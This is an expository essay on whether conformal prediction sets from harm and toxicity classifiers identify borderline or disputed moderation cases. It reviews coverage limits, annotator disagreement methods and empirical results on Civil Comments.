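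Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues call a two-label set an "ambiguity rejection", which they associate with overlapping classes or labelling mistakes. They call an empty set a "novelty rejection", for items that are rare or unlike the training data. On this interpretation, a two-label set would tell us something about the item, but the interpretation doesn't fit a score based on the classifier's probabilities with a shared threshold. In the table, the bike-lock request would be ambiguous at α = 15% and novel at α = 25%, although its relation to the training data is the same. Reading {safe, harmful} as "both true" and the empty set as "neither" has the same problem.

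Interpreting two-label sets as borderline requests and empty sets as unfamiliar ones works better with some other scores. Suppose that a label's nonconformity score is the distance from the request to the nearest training example with that label, and that the threshold is 2. A request at distance 1 from a known harmful request and 1.5 from a known safe one gets both labels. A request at distances 5 and 6 gets neither, and it is unlike the training data. Unlike probabilities, the two distances don't have to add up to 1, so two-label and empty sets can both occur at the same α.

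Small changes in how the score is defined matter, though. Krstajic (2020), in *A critical assessment of conformal prediction methods applied in binary classification settings*, discusses an early score that divides the distance to the nearest example with the same label by the distance to the nearest example with a different label. For the request at distances 5 and 6, the two labels score 0.83 and 1.2. A request at distances 0.5 and 0.6 gets the same scores, although it is close to examples of both labels and the first request is far from any example. Krstajic also doubts that a classifier's probability, which many applied papers use as the score, measures how different an item is from the training examples.

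### Coverage and the individual request

Coverage is an average over many requests, and Krstajic shows how little it implies about any one of them. A 90% coverage guarantee therefore gives little support to the operational view, though a supporter might cite it as reliable information about the request. If 950 of 1,000 items get both labels and 50 get none, coverage is 95% and the system has classified nothing. Coverage of 86% can come from 86% two-label sets and 14% empty ones, or from single labels that are 86% correct and 14% wrong.

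In Vovk's spam experiment, the average error rate with a shared threshold was 5.75%, close to the 5% target, but the rate was 3.64% for ordinary email and 9.06% for spam. It also differed between messages with few dollar signs (6.70%) and those with many (2.86%). Class-conditional calibration corrects the gap between spam and ordinary email, but it doesn't correct every gap of this kind.

No method can guarantee useful coverage for each individual item without assumptions about the data. Vovk proved that if a method covers every item with probability at least 1−α, whatever process generates the items, then its set for almost every item must include each label with probability at least 1−α. At α = 10%, "safe" and "harmful" would each be in the set at least 90% of the time, so at least 80% of sets would contain both. This would be true for a request for a soup recipe as well as for the bike-lock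 request.

The proof compares two worlds. Suppose that in the first, a method often leaves "harmful" out of the prediction sets for some narrow group of soup requests. The second world is the same except that every request in this group is harmful. If the group is rare enough, calibration sets from the two worlds will almost always look the same, so the method will leave out "harmful" about as often in the second world, where it is the correct label. The guarantee must hold in both worlds, so the method can't leave "harmful" out that often in either. A method that ignores the request and returns both labels 90% of the time and neither label 10% of the time meets the requirement exactly.

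The theorem does not apply to an item that has a positive probability of recurring exactly, and strictly speaking any written request has such a probability. But this exception helps only when the calibration data contain many copies of the same request, and few requests are that common.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) studies a weaker guarantee, which requires coverage of at least 1 − α within every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. An ordinary conformal method can achieve this by running at an error rate of α × δ. With α = 10% and δ = 5%, that means 99.5% coverage overall, which in moderation would send a great many requests to review. The paper proves that, for predictions of numerical outcomes, no method free of assumptions about the data does essentially better.

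Guarantees for groups that the team names in advance are more practical. Vovk suggests at least about 100 calibration examples for a typical group, so a team could set separate thresholds for each language or policy clause. It could not do this for borderline requests without first identifying them, which the two-label set was supposed to do.

### Clear cases with two labels and borderline cases with one

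Treating two-label sets as borderline cases can flag clear requests and miss borderline ones. Suppose someone asks for a soup recipe in Welsh, and a classifier with almost no Welsh in its training data scores the request 0.5. With q = 0.65, the request gets both labels and goes to a reviewer, though anyone who reads Welsh could see at once that it is safe. Suppose someone else asks for a letter that will make a former partner feel guilty about leaving. Careful people could disagree about whether helping is harmful, but the request contains no alarming words, so the classifier scores it 0.04. It gets only the "safe" label, and the system writes the letter.

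A reviewer will notice the soup recipe because it is in the queue, but nobody will notice the letter unless the team also samples requests with single-label sets. A team that studies only its queue can find out how many clear cases it reviews needlessly, but not how many borderline cases it misses. To estimate the second number, it needs to have people judge a random sample of requests and compare their judgements with the prediction sets.

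*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives examples of classifiers that are confident and wrong. In one, a classifier correctly labels a film review as negative. The review begins by saying that "this sorry movie" should never have been made, and changing "this" to "that" makes the classifier label it positive. If a harm classifier were as sensitive to wording, two requests that any reader would treat alike could get different prediction sets.

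### Uncertainty that more information would remove

Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which more information could remove, from aleatoric uncertainty, which it could not. In their example, someone who knows no Swahili might give equal probabilities to a coin landing heads or tails and to the word "kichwa" meaning "head" or "tail". A dictionary would remove the uncertainty about the word but not about the coin.

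A harm score of 0.5 can come from either kind of uncertainty. The classifier may have trained on thousands of similar requests, half of them labeled "harmful", or on none. Calibration doesn't separate these possibilities, because it uses only the score. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias and someone who is certain the coin is fair would both give heads a probability of one half. They write that the role of the two kinds of uncertainty in conformal prediction is "not immediately clear".

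The distinction also depends on what information the classifier receives. Two classes that overlap on one feature may separate completely when a second is added. A classifier that receives only the text of the bike-lock request can't distinguish owners from thieves, however many examples it trains on. If its input also showed whether the account had registered the bike a year earlier, many of these requests would become clear.

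Even uncertainty that no information could remove is different from vagueness. A coin toss may be unpredictable, but "heads" clearly applies to one outcome and not to the other. A vague word can also have very predictable labels. Suppose a policy team tells its annotators to label every mild joke at another user's expense "toxic". A classifier could learn this convention, score such jokes at 0.97 and return a single label for nearly all of them, even if people outside the team disagreed about whether the jokes were toxic.

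### Borderline as an administrative category

Supporters of the operational view can accept this objection and still defend treating two-label cases as borderline. Airport staff search a bag by hand when the scanner leaves them unsure what is in it. A better scanner would lead them to search different bags, but they can use the current scanner without a theory of what makes a bag suspicious. An administrative category such as "borderline" may likewise depend on the instrument, provided that people apply it consistently and know what it is for.

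Fixing the thresholds in advance gives the category much of this consistency. As long as the classifier, calibration set, nonconformity score and α stay the same, the same text always gets the same set, and nobody can move a cut-off to suit a favoured customer. People who classify borderline cases by eye are often less consistent. The team can guard against the switch by checking before launch whether its thresholds produce a band or a gap, and by escalating requests that fall in either.

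Under this defence, "borderline" means only that a particular version of the classifier could not rule out either label at particular error rates. The team can't tell a user that a request was borderline under the policy, because another classifier might have cleared it. Two companies with identical policies but different classifiers will have different borderline cases. If the queue grows after a classifier update, the team can't conclude that users are sending more contentious requests.

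This matters little if the team only wants to decide where to send a few reviewers, but it matters more if the team treats users differently when a request is unclear. Suppose the team gives users the benefit of the doubt in borderline cases and defines those cases by two-label sets. A clear threat in a dialect that the classifier handles badly would get the benefit of the doubt, while a debatable request that the classifier scored at 0.93 would not.

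## Prediction sets that cover disagreement among people

Ordinary conformal prediction assumes that each item has one correct label, which in moderation data is usually a majority vote. If six of ten annotators call a comment toxic, the dataset labels it "toxic" and calibration ignores the other four. Supporters of a third view think this is why two-label sets match contested items poorly. They would calibrate on the distribution of annotators' answers, so that a prediction set also has to account for the minority's answers.

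### What a majority vote leaves out

Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, point out that calibrating on voted labels guarantees coverage only of voted labels. They demonstrate this on artificial data from three overlapping groups, where they knew how likely each point was to come from each group. Sets calibrated on each point's most likely group covered that group 95% of the time, but covered the group that actually produced the point significantly less often.

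The gap matters when annotators often disagree, as they do about abusive language. Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, found that annotators in four content-moderation datasets were unanimous on 36% of tweets rated for violence, 11% of YouTube comments rated for acceptability, 2% of tweets rated for hate speech and 0.5% of messages rated for offensiveness. The annotators used four- or five-point scales, and a yes/no question would produce more agreement. Unanimity was also less likely in the last dataset because about 32 people rated each message.

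*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) reviews work that treats disagreement as information about an item that majority voting discards. It also cites an argument that when annotators genuinely disagree, there is no unique correct label to measure a classifier against. In such cases, it is still clear what it means for a prediction set to contain the label that a randomly chosen annotator would give, but not what it means for the set to contain the correct label.

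### A perfect classifier and 200 contested comments

Suppose that people are unanimous about 800 of 1,000 comments and split 60/40 on the other 200. A perfect classifier gives each comment a harm score equal to the share of people who would call it harmful. If the majority vote sets each comment's label, the nonconformity score is 0 for the unanimous comments and 0.4 for the split ones. The threshold q therefore never exceeds 0.4, so a label needs a probability of at least 0.6 to enter the prediction set, and no comment gets both labels at any α.

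If each comment's label is the answer of one randomly chosen person instead of the majority's, about 80 of the 200 split comments will get the minority's label, which has a nonconformity score of 0.6. Sets that contain only the majority's label then cover 92% of the answers. Reaching 95% coverage requires covering 30 more answers. Including both labels for a split comment covers 0.4 more answers on average, so at least 75 of the split comments, or three-eighths, need both labels.

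The standard recipe treats the 200 split comments alike, because they have the same two probabilities. With a large calibration set, it gives these results:

| Target coverage | q | Sets for the split comments | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0 | Empty | 80% |
| 90% | 0.4 | Majority label only | 92% |
| 95% | 0.6 | {safe, harmful} | 100% |

At 95% coverage, using sampled labels puts every contested comment in the review queue and no unanimous one, as expected under the third view. At 90%, it flags none of the contested comments. Two-label sets appear only when α is smaller than the average share of people who hold the minority opinion, which is 8% here. The previous section's rule about the classifier's error rate still applies, but an "error" now means disagreeing with a randomly chosen person.

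The classifier also has to identify which comments divide people. Suppose it predicts every majority correctly but always gives "harmful" a probability of 0 or 1. Each minority answer then has a nonconformity score of 1. At a 95% target, q is 1, and all 1,000 comments get both labels. The sampled labels determine how much disagreement the sets have to cover, but which comments get both labels depends on the classifier.

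Lai and colleagues tested four open language models, with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters, and found that nonconformity scores rose with annotator disagreement. The relationship was weaker in datasets where the models often chose a label that no annotator had chosen. When the models made such choices, the larger ones were more confident than the smaller ones.

### Calibrating on sampled labels

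Stutz and colleagues call their method Monte Carlo conformal prediction. In the terms used so far, it has five steps.

1. Collect several people's labels for each of the n calibration items and turn them into a distribution. If six of ten say "harmful", the item gets 0.6 for "harmful" and 0.4 for "safe".
2. Draw m labels at random from each item's distribution.
3. Compute the nonconformity score of every drawn label, which gives m × n scores.
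4. Sort the scores from largest to smallest and take the one in position ⌊αm(n+1)⌋ − m + 1, where the brackets mean "round down". Call it q.
5. Build prediction sets from q as before.

With 19 items, α = 10% and one draw per item, q is the second largest of 19 scores, as in ordinary conformal prediction. With ten draws per item, q is the 11th largest of 190 scores.

With one label drawn per calibration item (m = 1), the set contains a label drawn from the new item's distribution with probability at least 1 − α, by the usual counting argument. This is exactly the guarantee the third view requires, but the threshold depends heavily on which labels happen to be drawn. Drawing more labels per item makes the threshold steadier but breaks exchangeability, because each calibration item appears several times and the new item only once. For m ≥ 2, Stutz and colleagues prove coverage of at least 1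 − 2α, so setting α at 5% guarantees only 90% coverage. In their experiments, average coverage was still close to 1 − α.

The factor of two comes from averaging. Each round of draws gives every label a p-value, and the method in effect averages these p-values over the m rounds. In a single round, the correct label's p-value is 5% or lower at most 5% of the time, but the average can be that low more often. For example, suppose two p-values are each spread evenly between 0 and 1. When the first is below 10%, the second is 10% minus the first, and otherwise the two are equal. Their average is then exactly 5% whenever the first is below 10%, which happens 10% of the time.

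Stutz and colleagues also give a version with coverage of at least (1 − α)(1 − δ), where δ is a small probability that the team chooses. It sets aside N calibration items to estimate the distribution of the averaged p-values, then adds a safety margin of √(ln(2/δ)/2N) to every label's corrected p-value. If the margin exceeds α, the method can't exclude any label. With α = 5% and δ = 1%, N must be at least 1,060 for any request to get a prediction set with only one label.

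Later papers keep the 1 − α guarantee without the extra data. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) replaces p-values with e-values, which are non-negative numbers that average at most 1 for a correct label. An average of e-values is still an e-value, so the guarantee holds however many labels the method draws. *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (Walls, Barry and colleagues, 2026) instead takes each label's largest p-value over the m rounds. This is the same as merging m ordinary prediction sets, so the result can grow but never shrink as m increases.

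Stutz and colleagues tested their method on photographs of skin conditions, with 1,949 test cases and 419 possible conditions. Dermatologists had ranked the plausible conditions for each case. A condition got one point from each doctor who ranked it first, half a point for second place and so on, and these points determined its share. Sets calibrated on the top condition alone, with a target of 73%, covered only 62% of the doctors' shares on average. Calibrating on ten sampled labels per case raised average coverage to the target over 100 random splits of the data, but increased the average set size from 2.66 conditions to 4.57. In one example, sets calibrated on the top condition alone could miss melanoma, which the doctors had considered.

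This is good evidence that voted labels understate disagreement, but it applies only partly to moderation. A prediction set of four or five skin conditions is still informative, whereas one containing both "safe" and "harmful" rules nothing out. A skin condition also has a true diagnosis, though finding it may take invasive and expensive tests. The dermatologists' disagreement therefore marks relative borderline cases and is little evidence about whether the term "skin cancer" is vague.

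### An interval for the share of people who say "harmful"

Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors*, build prediction sets that contain distributions over labels, such as "60% harmful, 40% safe", instead of single labels. A set of probability distributions is called a credal set. The classifier trains on distributions of annotators' labels and predicts a distribution for each new item. An item's nonconformity score is the distance between its predicted and actual distributions, and the threshold q comes from the calibration set in the usual way. The prediction set contains every distribution within distance q of the predicted one.

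One of their distances is total variation, which adds up the differences between two distributions label by label and halves the sum. With two labels, let p be the share of people who say "harmful" and h the share that the classifier predicts. The shares for "harmful" differ by |p − h| and the shares for "safe" differ by |(1−p) − (1−h)|, which is the same number, so the distance is |p − h|. The prediction set is the interval from h − q to h + q, cut off at 0 and 1.

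If q = 0.15, the interval is 30% to 60% for the bike-lock request (h = 0.45) and 0% to 17% for a soup recipe (h = 0.02). Under exchangeability, the interval contains the item's actual share with probability at least 1 − α. A moderator can see directly from these intervals that opinion about the bike-lock request is divided.

Ordinary prediction sets are a special case. If each calibration item has only one label, its recorded share is either 0 or 1, and |p − h| is the ordinary nonconformity score. The ordinary set includes "safe" when the interval reaches 0% and "harmful" when it reaches 100%.

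| Interval for the share saying "harmful" | Corresponding ordinary set | What the interval allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 17% | {safe} | Few or no people say "harmful" |
| 30% to 60% | Empty | Opinion is divided |
| 0% to 100% | {safe, harmful} | Anything, including unanimity either way |

A two-label set therefore means we know nothing about how people would split. The bike-lock request got both labels in the first worked example because its interval, 0.45 plus or minus 0.65, covered every possible share. The middle row shows clear evidence of divided opinion, but an ordinary system would report it as an empty set.

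Javanmardi and colleagues tested the method on 3,113 pairs of sentences from ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether the first sentence of each pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The dataset's builders had picked pairs on which five earlier annotators had reached only weak majorities. In each of ten random splits, Javanmardi and colleagues used 500 pairs for calibration and 500 for testing. Average coverage met or exceeded the target at every error rate they tried. The test didn't involve harmful content, and few moderation teams could pay 100 people to judge each item.

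Smaller panels give noisier estimates of how a population divides. If a population is evenly split, ten randomly chosen people will divide 7–3 or more unevenly about a third of the time. With panels of ten, the guarantee covers the share in such a panel, not the share in the whole population. To extend it to the population, Javanmardi and colleagues lower the error rate slightly and widen the interval by a tolerance for the noise. For an evenly split population, covering 95% of panels of ten needs a tolerance of a little over 0.3, which would stretch the bike-lock interval to between 0% and about 90%. The extra width may be unnecessary in practice. In their simulations, uncorrected sets reached the target coverage for the true distribution in almost every scenario, even with one sampled label per item, because noisy calibration made the sets too wide. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation*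 (2026), which is about training classifiers, treats the majority's share as a minimum, so six "harmful" votes out of ten would mean that between 60% and 100% of people say "harmful".

Every interval also has the same width before it is cut off at 0% and 100%, however familiar the item is. The Welsh soup recipe from the previous section, with a harm score of 0.5, would get an interval from 35% to 65%, a confident but false prediction that Welsh readers disagree about whether it is harmful. Javanmardi and colleagues offer an alternative score that uses the classifier's estimate of its own uncertainty, so an unfamiliar request can get a wider interval. This helps only if the classifier's uncertainty estimate is higher for unfamiliar requests.

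A team still has to decide which intervals to escalate. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) notes that there is no unique way to turn a set of distributions back into a set of labels. A team could escalate every interval that includes 50%, or every interval that lies entirely between 20% and 80%. Only the first rule would send the two-label case in the table to review.

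### Disagreement without vagueness

People also disagree for reasons unrelated to vague words. Suppose that all 1,000 comments are clear, but annotators click the wrong button 8% of the time. A perfect classifier learns this error rate and gives every comment's correct label a probability of 0.92. A single-label set again covers a random annotator's answer 92% of the time. At a 95% target, q is 0.92 and a label needs a probability of only 0.08, so every comment gets both labels. A majority vote among five annotators who make these errors independently would give the wrong label to only about one comment in 220.

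Defenders can reply that a team should remove careless answers before it samples, for example by mixing in items with known answers and asking annotators some questions twice. The sampling method allows this, and Stutz and colleagues leave open how a team combines its annotators' answers into a distribution. But the team has to distinguish careless answers from unusual opinions, and an annotator who often disagrees with the others could be giving either.

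People who agree about what "harmful" means may also disagree because context is missing, as with the ambiguous request about taking out a neighbour. Escalation still makes sense there because a reviewer might be able to see the rest of the conversation, but it might be better for the chatbot to ask the user what they meant.

Annotators can also agree on cases that are unclear. Walls and colleagues asked 14 astronomers to sort 1,256 images of radio galaxies into three types, and eight took part. Several said that when an image was too blurred to tell, they defaulted to one type. Their answers then agreed on images that none of them could classify, and sampling labels from those answers would treat the images as clear. A moderation policy that tells annotators to choose "safe" when in doubt would have the same effect. Walls and colleagues received an average of 3.7 new labels per image and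 concluded that the difficulty of obtaining label distributions severely limits the method in their field.

Disagreement over values is a harder problem. Suppose half of the annotators find a comment containing a reclaimed slur harmless and half find it toxic, and each is certain and would give the same answer next month. None of them regards the comment as borderline. For a second comment, every annotator is unsure, and half happen to say "toxic". In both cases 50% of the labels are "toxic", so the comments get the same distribution of sampled labels and the same interval. Asking each annotator again a month later would distinguish the two comments, but it would double the cost of labelling.

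Some philosophers hold that competent speakers may go either way on a borderline case. Disagreement between people would then be an expected symptom of vagueness, though not enough to prove it. Defenders reply, more practically, that a moderation team should escalate contested value questions whether or not the word is vague, because someone will have to answer for the decision. This is a good reason to have the review queue, but defenders who rely on it give up the claim that the queue identifies borderline cases.

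### Whose answers a set covers

The share of annotators who call an item harmful depends on who the annotators are. Suppose 10% of one group and 90% of another would call a joke harmful. If the first group supplies 80% of the annotators, the overall share is 26%, and with q = 0.15 the interval runs from 11% to 41%. If each group supplies half, the share is 50% and the interval runs from 35% to 65%. The joke and everyone's opinion of it are the same in both cases, but a rule that escalates intervals containing 50% would send the joke to review only in the second case.

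*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) treats each item as having a single probability of a positive label, and explicitly assumes that the annotators represent the wider population. That assumption is hard to meet for abusive language. Lai and colleagues cite research showing that annotators' beliefs, identities and demographics correlate with how toxic they find a message.

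In their own experiment, Lai and colleagues examined which annotators language models resemble. They profiled the models' scores on items where a model had chosen a label that no annotator chose, then compared these profiles with those of individual annotators in the offensiveness dataset. If the models resembled all groups equally, 25% of each group would be among the quarter of annotators closest to the models. For model profiles built from the other three datasets, the figure was 21–22% for men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa, the largest group in the pool, and 28–29% for women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. They suggest that the models' pretraining text under-represents some perspectives. But they reduced every profile to three numbers, and the results were almost identical across four models and three datasets, so their way of measuring similarity may partly explain the pattern.

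Stutz and colleagues' prediction sets depend on the annotators, but majority voting depends on them just as much. They argue, fairly, that their method makes the usual hidden assumptions explicit without adding more. In the joke example, majority voting with the first pool would record "safe" and lose the fact that a fifth of the annotators mostly disagreed. A distribution keeps that information, and a team that also records each annotator's group can work out what a different pool would have said.

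The team can also weight the sampling towards people a policy is meant to protect, such as the targets of a slur. This changes which comments get two labels without requiring new answers, but someone has to justify the weights. Lai and colleagues instead suggest using group records to send uncertain items to the reviewers whose judgement the model is least likely to reproduce.

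## Whether two-label sets match human disagreement about toxic comments

Most systems calibrate on majority votes, but their two-label sets might still pick out the comments that people dispute. When annotators split almost evenly, the majority label is nearly random, so a classifier trained on such labels should give those comments middling scores. Researchers have tested the strength of this tendency mostly on Civil Comments, a collection of about two million public comments from 2015 to 2017 that Google's Jigsaw unit released with toxicity labels from 8,899 annotators.

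### Errors and disagreements as targets for review

The Wikipedia example by Angelopoulos and Bates could not address this question, because its one-sided method never returns two labels. In *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (2024), Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz report finding no other use of conformal prediction for detecting toxic language.

They took one of their main measures, review efficiency, from Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), who had used other estimates of a classifier's uncertainty to decide which comments moderators should see. Review efficiency is the share of comments sent to moderators that the classifier would have got wrong. If a team reviews 100 comments and the classifier would have got 40 of them wrong, review efficiency is 40%.

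Review efficiency measures how well a system finds classifier errors, which are not always disputed comments. If the classifier marks a joke in an unfamiliar dialect as toxic when every annotator called it harmless, sending the joke to review counts as a success. If annotators split six to four over another comment and the classifier predicts the majority label, reviewing that comment counts as wasted effort. A system can therefore score well on review efficiency while being bad at finding borderline cases, so a test of two-label sets needs a separate measure of disagreement.

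### A test on 38,855 comments

Villate-Castillo and colleagues kept only comments with at least ten annotators, which left 315,685 for training, 33,611 for calibration and 38,855 for testing. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to predict the label most annotators chose, and set α at 10%.

They also gave each comment a disagreement score. If a is the share of annotators who called the comment toxic, the score is

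d = 1 − 2 × |a − 0.5|.

A unanimous panel gives a score of 0, an 8–2 split gives 0.4, a 6–4 split gives 0.8 and an even split gives 1. Some of the models also learned to predict this score, with a conformal interval around the prediction. A comment went to review if its prediction set contained both labels or if the upper end of its interval exceeded a threshold the moderators chose.

The plain classifier is the best test of the operational view because it was trained to predict only toxicity, not disagreement. Villate-Castillo and colleagues calibrated it with a shared threshold and with a separate threshold for each class. The paper prints the inequality for the class-conditional sets the wrong way round, but the reported coverage of 90% fits the correct version. The table also gives the range for three joint models, which learned to predict toxicity and disagreement together.

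| Classifier and thresholds | Coverage | Two-label comments the classifier got wrong | Correlation between two-label status and disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, shared threshold | 90.1% | 41% | 0.28 |
| Plain, class-conditional | 90% | 35% | 0.24 |
| Joint models, shared threshold | About 90% | 41–42% | 0.28 |
| Joint models, class-conditional | About 90% | 35–37% | 0.25 |

Coverage reached the guaranteed level in every row. The classifier's best guess was wrong on 41% of the two-label comments, not far from the 50% expected from random guessing. Training the model to also predict disagreement barely changed which comments got two labels, and the best joint model raised the correlation only from 0.277 to 0.283.

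### How many comments got two labels

Villate-Castillo and colleagues list the size of the prediction sets among their measures but never report it, so we can't tell how long the review queue was. Their other figures allow a rough estimate. The plain classifier had an F1 score of 0.716 on all the test comments. F1 combines the share of toxic comments that a classifier catches with the share of its "toxic" verdicts that are right. If this score refers to the toxic class and 38.5% of the test comments are toxic, as in the whole selection, the classifier's error rate is between about 17%, if it mostly misses toxic comments, and about 31%, if it mostly raises false alarms.

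With an error rate above α, the shared threshold produces two-label sets and no empty ones. Coverage of 90.1% means that errors in single-label sets make up 9.9% of all comments. The remaining errors must be in two-label sets, where 41% of comments are errors, so

D = (error rate − 9.9%) / 0.41,

where D is again the share of comments with two labels. This gives a value between about 17% and 51%. If the classifier misses toxic comments as often as it raises false alarms, its error rate is 22% and D is about 29%.

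On that middle estimate, the classifier misclassifies about 14% of single-label comments and 41% of two-label ones, so a two-label set is a useful warning of an error. By the same calculation, the class-conditional queue would hold about 34% of comments. That would explain its lower review efficiency, because a longer queue includes more comments the classifier got right. Even the shorter queue would be far too long for a large platform to review.

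### What a correlation of 0.28 shows

The correlation in the table is a point-biserial correlation. This is the ordinary correlation coefficient for the case where one variable has only two values, here "two labels" and "one label". Let M₂ be the average disagreement score of two-label comments, M₁ the average for single-label comments, and s the standard deviation of all the scores. Then

r = (M₂ − M₁)/s × √(D(1−D)).

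The value is positive when two-label comments are more disputed on average. The formula in the paper subtracts the averages in the opposite order, but Villate-Castillo and colleagues treat a higher value as a closer match with disagreement. With r = 0.28 and D = 29%, the two averages are about 0.6 standard deviations apart. If s is about 0.25, the gap is about 0.15 on the disagreement scale. One changed vote on a panel of ten usually moves the score by 0.2, so the gap is about three-quarters of a vote.

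In a random pair of one two-label comment and one single-label comment, the two-label comment is the more disputed one about two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time by chance. This estimate assumes that the scores roughly follow a bell curve.

With nearly 39,000 test comments, a correlation of 0.28 is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the two-label sets contain some information about disagreement and don't reflect only the classifier's quirks. But the correlation is compatible with a review queue that includes many undisputed comments and leaves out many disputed ones. Villate-Castillo and colleagues call a comment ambiguous when its disagreement score reaches the moderators' threshold, and they report that the plain classifier could detect at most about 45% of ambiguous comments. More than half would get a single label, and the system would decide them without human review.

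The correlation of 0.28 is a little less disappointing given that it could not have reached 1. Even if the two-label comments had been the 29% with the highest disagreement scores, the correlation would have been only about 0.76, again assuming a bell curve. The scores are also noisy. When the population is evenly split over a comment, panels of ten give it an average disagreement score of only about 0.75, because their votes usually don't split five to five.

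Neither problem is unique to two-label sets, so it is fairer to compare these sets with another way of flagging comments. When the joint models flagged comments by predicted disagreement, the flag's correlation with the actual disagreement score reached 0.47. Predicting disagreement directly therefore works better, although the result depended on how the intervals were built. One method gave the joint models a correlation of only 0.15 to 0.20.

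Villate-Castillo and colleagues set the threshold for most of these models to catch 85% of ambiguous comments. At that setting, however, the model with the highest correlation also flagged 57% of the unambiguous ones, so it sent more than half of all comments to review. The conformal intervals were also wide, spanning on average about 0.63 or more of a scale from 0 to 1 at 90% coverage. An interval from 0.2 to 0.83 is compatible with both a 9–1 split and a 6–4 split, so it gives a moderator little information about a particular comment.

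### An unusually toxic sample

About 8% of the comments in the full dataset are toxic, compared with 38.5% of the selected comments, which have at least ten annotators each. Most of the selected comments also have disagreement scores above 0.4, which means at least three dissenters on a panel of ten. Villate-Castillo and colleagues acknowledge not testing their system on the more imbalanced data found in real moderation. They decided not to use a second dataset, of Wikipedia comments, partly because nearly all of its disagreement scores were between 0 and 0.1.

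The share of toxic comments could change the result completely. On the full dataset, calling every comment "non-toxic" would be wrong only about 8% of the time. Any classifier at least that accurate, recalibrated on such traffic with a shared threshold and α = 10%, would give no comment two labels, so the correlation between two-label status and disagreement would be undefined. A team could get two-label sets back by lowering α or setting separate thresholds, but it would have no reason to expect a correlation of 0.28 again.

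The annotators also saw most comments without the conversation around them. Villate-Castillo and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with unclear instructions and differences in how annotators work. As the previous section explained, disagreement from these sources is not evidence that "toxic" is vague. Some of the 0.28 may come from comments that were merely hard for both the annotators and the classifier to follow out of context.

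### The same comments with different classifiers

Another classifier's scores near 0.5 could match human disagreement better or worse than DistilBERT's. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) compares several classifiers on Civil Comments. The paper doesn't build conformal sets, but it measures how close each score is to 0.5. When both labels share a threshold, comments get two labels in order of this closeness as α falls, starting with the closest.

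Yadav used the AUROC to measure how well this order picks out the quarter of comments with the most disagreement. Here, the AUROC is the chance that a random comment from that quarter scores closer to 0.5 than a random comment from the rest. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table shows his results on 435 comments that every classifier scored, along with an AUROC for telling toxic from non-toxic comments.

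| Classifier | Telling toxic from non-toxic | Finding the most disputed comments |
|---|---|---|
| "System One", a cheap commercial model that Yadav leaves anonymous | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| gpt-oss-120b, a general open-weights language model | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Detoxify, trained on Wikipedia comments | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| HateBERT, fine-tuned on Civil Comments | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Perspective, Google's toxicity service | 0.95 | 0.75 |
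| Detoxify, trained on Civil Comments | 0.97 | 0.77 |

The better a classifier separated toxic from non-toxic comments, the better its middling scores identified disputed ones. One explanation is that a weak classifier gives middling scores to many comments that it can't interpret. A strong classifier does this less often, so a larger share of its middling scores fall on comments that split the annotators almost evenly. The link between accuracy and finding disputed comments is the most encouraging evidence for the operational view in any of these experiments.

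Two things weaken this evidence. HateBERT, Perspective and the second Detoxify model were all trained on Civil Comments, possibly on the same comments that Yadav tested, so they may have partly memorised the labels people gave them. The sample is also small, at 435 comments, so each figure in the last column is uncertain by about 0.06 either way. That is too little to explain the whole gap between 0.56 and 0.77, but neighbouring rows could be in the wrong order.

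The classifiers whose middling scores best identify disputed comments produce the fewest two-label sets at a given α. The top classifier probably misclassifies fewer than one in ten of these comments at its best cut-off, so at α = 10% a shared threshold might give it no two-label sets. A moderation team would then have to lower α to get any, and could reasonably choose α based on how many comments its reviewers can read.

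Yadav tested System One on a much larger sample of 142,658 comments, chosen to include many disputed ones. The system's AUROC for finding disputed comments was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. Comments it scored 0.97 were called toxic by only 49% of annotators on average. A comment thanking another user for demonstrating the lack of a functioning brain scored 0.96, although only 59% of annotators called it toxic. A sarcastic comment about blaming 49 dead victims also scored 0.96, and 70% of annotators did not consider it toxic. Both would get the single label "toxic" unless q were at least 0.96.

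Conformal calibration would restore coverage for System One by raising q. But disputed comments are spread across the whole range of scores, so the two-label band would also include many undisputed comments.

### Disputed comments and costly mistakes

Yadav also tested the scores as a guide to saving money, and System One's closeness to 0.5 did fairly well. He set the cost at 5 for leaving up a toxic comment, 1 for removing a harmless one and 0.5 for a review, and used the share of annotators who called a comment toxic as the probability that it was. If half of them called it toxic, removing it has an expected cost of 0.5, the same as a review, so a review saves nothing. If a sixth of them did, leaving it up and removing it both have an expected cost of 0.83, so a review saves 0.33. With these costs, reviews save the most on comments that five out of six annotators find acceptable.

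Choosing the comments whose System One scores were closest to 0.5 gave a cost score of 0.504, averaged over all possible queue lengths, where lower is better. Random choice scored 0.546 and perfect choice 0.417. Yadav attributes the gain over random choice to a coincidence. System One overestimates toxicity so much that a score of 0.5 corresponds to only about 24% of annotators saying "toxic", which is close to the one-sixth at which reviews reduce cost the most. After he corrected the scores, this method did slightly worse than random choice.

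Yadav's results help to explain how the same prediction sets can produce both the 41% and the 0.28 figures. Two-label sets can be good at catching the classifier's mistakes but only fair at catching comments that divide people. A team has to decide whether its reviewers should focus on mistakes or disputed comments. For disputed comments, Yadav recommends a signal that has been checked against annotators.

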